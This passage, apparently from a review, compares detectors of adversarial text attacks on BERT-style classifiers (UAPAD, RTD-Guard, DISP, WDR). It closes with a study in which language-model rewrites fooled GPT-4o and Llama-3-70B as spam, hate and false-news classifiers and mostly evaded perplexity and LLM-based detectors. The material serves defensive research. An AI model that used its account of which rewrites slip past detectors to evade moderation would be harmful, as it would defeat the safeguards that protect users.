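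To check a new text, UAPAD runs the classifier on the text's input vectors $x$ and again on $x + w\delta$, with $w = 0.5$. It flags the text if the two predicted labels differ. At half strength, the perturbation is usually too weak to change a clean text's label but strong enough to change the label of an attacked text that lies just across the decision boundary. The two runs can happen in parallel, so checking 1,500 SST-2 texts took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for classification alone.

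Unlike RTD-Guard, UAPAD needs the classifier's gradients to compute $\delta$ and access to the classifier's input vectors to apply it. It also relies more directly on attacked texts being close to the boundary, so it would probably have trouble with far-boundary examples, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

### What changes when the test includes failed attacks

Gao and colleagues ran two tests of UAPAD on BERT. The easier test contained only successful attacks, while the harder one also included failed attempts, which a detector was supposed to flag too. The table shows accuracy on AG News, first for the easier test and then for the harder one.

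| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAPAD | 95.8% → 88.6% | 94.4% → 86.3% | 94.9% → 92.0% |
| DISP | 86.7% → 86.1% | 86.9% → 85.4% | 83.5% → 83.1% |
| RDE | 85.0% → 85.1% | 85.8% → 77.0% | 88.2% → 86.6% |
| FGWS | 68.3% → 64.7% | 75.0% → 67.7% | 68.2% → 64.1% |

A failed attempt is still on the correct side of the boundary, and sometimes a long way from it, so UAPAD's push may not change its label. If a share $s$ of attempts succeeds, recall over all attempts is

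$$R = s\,R_{\text{success}} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{failed}}.$$

UAPAD's accuracy on TextFooler fell by 7.2 points. In a balanced test with an unchanged false positive rate, this means recall fell by 14.4 points. If 19% of the attempts failed, as in the 2022 benchmark, recall must have been about 76 points lower on the failed attempts than on the successes. This rough estimate suggests that UAPAD misses most failed TextFooler attacks. The overall score falls only modestly because TextFooler seldom fails. The drop could be much larger with BAE, which fails about six times out of seven on AG News.

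DISP lost at most 1.5 points. It looks for altered words, and a failed attempt can contain as many as a successful one.

The harder test is closer to real use. If an attacker runs TextFooler against a live service, nearly all of its queries don't change the prediction, and a detector that flagged them could expose the attack before it succeeded. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the classifier sends only finished texts, but some of those will fail against the real one. But missing a failed attempt does less harm than missing a successful one, since the classifier's answer is still right. Separate recall figures for failed and successful attempts would be more useful than one combined score.

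RTD-Guard might catch some failed attacks because its squared score counts a rise in confidence as well as a fall. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of Business from 0.98 to 0.60 and then stops. If masking the replacements raises the probability to 0.95, the score is 0.12 and RTD-Guard flags the text. Zhu and colleagues' test data can't show how often this happens, because the 2022 benchmark leaves out failed attacks.

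Gao and colleagues' exact figures may be unreliable. For PWWS in the harder test, they report an accuracy of 86.3% and an F1 of 81.4, but on the balanced test they describe, with 1,500 clean and 1,500 attacked texts, that accuracy implies an F1 of at least 84.1. RDE's results in the harder test are also the same for SST-2 and IMDB except for one number, and this duplication looks like a copying error. Still, UAPAD's accuracy fell on all three AG News attacks.

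### Comparisons with detectors trained on attacks

The best evidence that a detector can work without attack examples comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested RTD-Guard and WDR with the same texts, attacks and target classifier. RTD-Guard's recall on AG News was 1.0 to 6.7 points higher than that of WDR, which was trained on attack examples. But Zhu and colleagues don't say which attacks produced those examples, so some of the four attacks in the test may have been missing from WDR's training data.

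Rusert compared UAPAD with WDR on 1,000 PWWS examples and 1,000 clean texts from AG News. UAPAD and WDR were 94.1% and 94.0% accurate with ALBERT as the target, 90.8% and 92.3% with RoBERTa, and 94.1% and 93.3% with DistilBERT. These differences are too small to show that either detector is better. WDR was 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate on IMDB, and UAPAD was 2 to 26 points more accurate on Rotten Tomatoes.

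In this comparison, Rusert used attacked texts to tune UAPAD, choosing the strength $w$ that gave the best detection accuracy for each target. On AG News, the chosen value ranged from 0.2 for ALBERT to 1.6 for RoBERTa. Gao and colleagues' fixed value of 0.5 might therefore work poorly on some classifiers, and a defender without attack examples would have trouble finding a better one. Even with the tuned values, UAPAD wrongly flagged 9.6 to 14.7% of unaltered AG News texts.

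On AG News, UAPAD beats DISP, which trains on artificial alterations, by 7.5 to 11.4 points when the test includes only successful attacks. When failed attacks are included, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points on TextFooler and 0.9 on PWWS, but is still 8.9 on BERT-Attack. Much of UAPAD's apparent advantage therefore comes from leaving failed attacks out of the test.

No fair comparison exists with most other trained detectors. TCAB has no AG News texts, and AdvNet's eleven attack types include deletions and changes of word order. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* reports results for RoBERTa and DeBERTa rather than BERT. RTD-Guard and UAPAD haven't been tested on the same texts either. Both papers cover TextFooler and PWWS attacks against BERT on AG News, but one reports recall at a fixed false positive rate and the other reports accuracy.

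### Rewrites by language models

A language model can rewrite a whole message instead of replacing single words. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewrites on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, general-purpose language models given written instructions to detect spam, hateful or toxic comments, and false news claims. The rewrites fooled the models in 25 to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the model, while an earlier attack that made small changes, such as typing errors and synonyms, succeeded at most 1.2% of the time. The paper didn't test TextFooler or the other attacks in the BERT datasets, so those might do better than the earlier attack.

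Sultana and colleagues then tried to detect the successful rewrites. At a false positive rate of 1%, a perplexity detector missed 77 to 100% of them, and more than 90% in 18 of 20 tests. Flagging texts at random at the same rate would miss 99%. A detector that measured perplexity over short stretches of text missed 98 to 100%. The rewrites read like ordinary text, so perplexity did little to distinguish them.

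A language model prompted to look for attacks did even worse. It missed 92 to 100% of the rewrites, and in 19 of the 20 tests it flagged a larger share of the clean texts than of the rewrites. On one set of toxic comments, it flagged 31.6% of the clean texts and 5.3% of the rewrites. But it caught every prompt injection with no false alarms.

Some of these misses may not be detector errors, because the classifier's new label may be correct if a rewrite is no longer abusive or no longer works as spam. Sultana and colleagues noticed that the rewritten comments were often less aggressive than the originals, and that rewritten spam had often lost its links and phone numbers.

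They didn't test RTD-Guard, UAPAD or any other detector from the BERT literature. RTD-Guard would probably do poorly on rewritten sentences, because they have no isolated replacements for its discriminator to find. It also needs the classifier's probabilities, which a service may not return. UAPAD needs more access still, and Rusert couldn't run it on T5, a model that classifies by generating the label as text. WDR and FGWS worked on T5. On PWWS examples, WDR was 75.6% accurate for Rotten Tomatoes and 80.4% for SST-2, while FGWS was 82.2% and 81.8% accurate.

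Another of Sultana and colleagues' experiments suggests that the rewrites are less fragile than word-level attacks. They paraphrased the successful rewrites and classified them again. The correct label came back for 14 to 40% of the spam messages but for at most 10% of the other texts. Paraphrasing may have softened the hateful comments, which would make the correct label less likely to return. That can't explain the result for the false news claims, which was also between 0 and 10%. A detector that alters a text and checks whether the prediction changes would miss most of these rewrites if its alterations had no more effect than a paraphrase.
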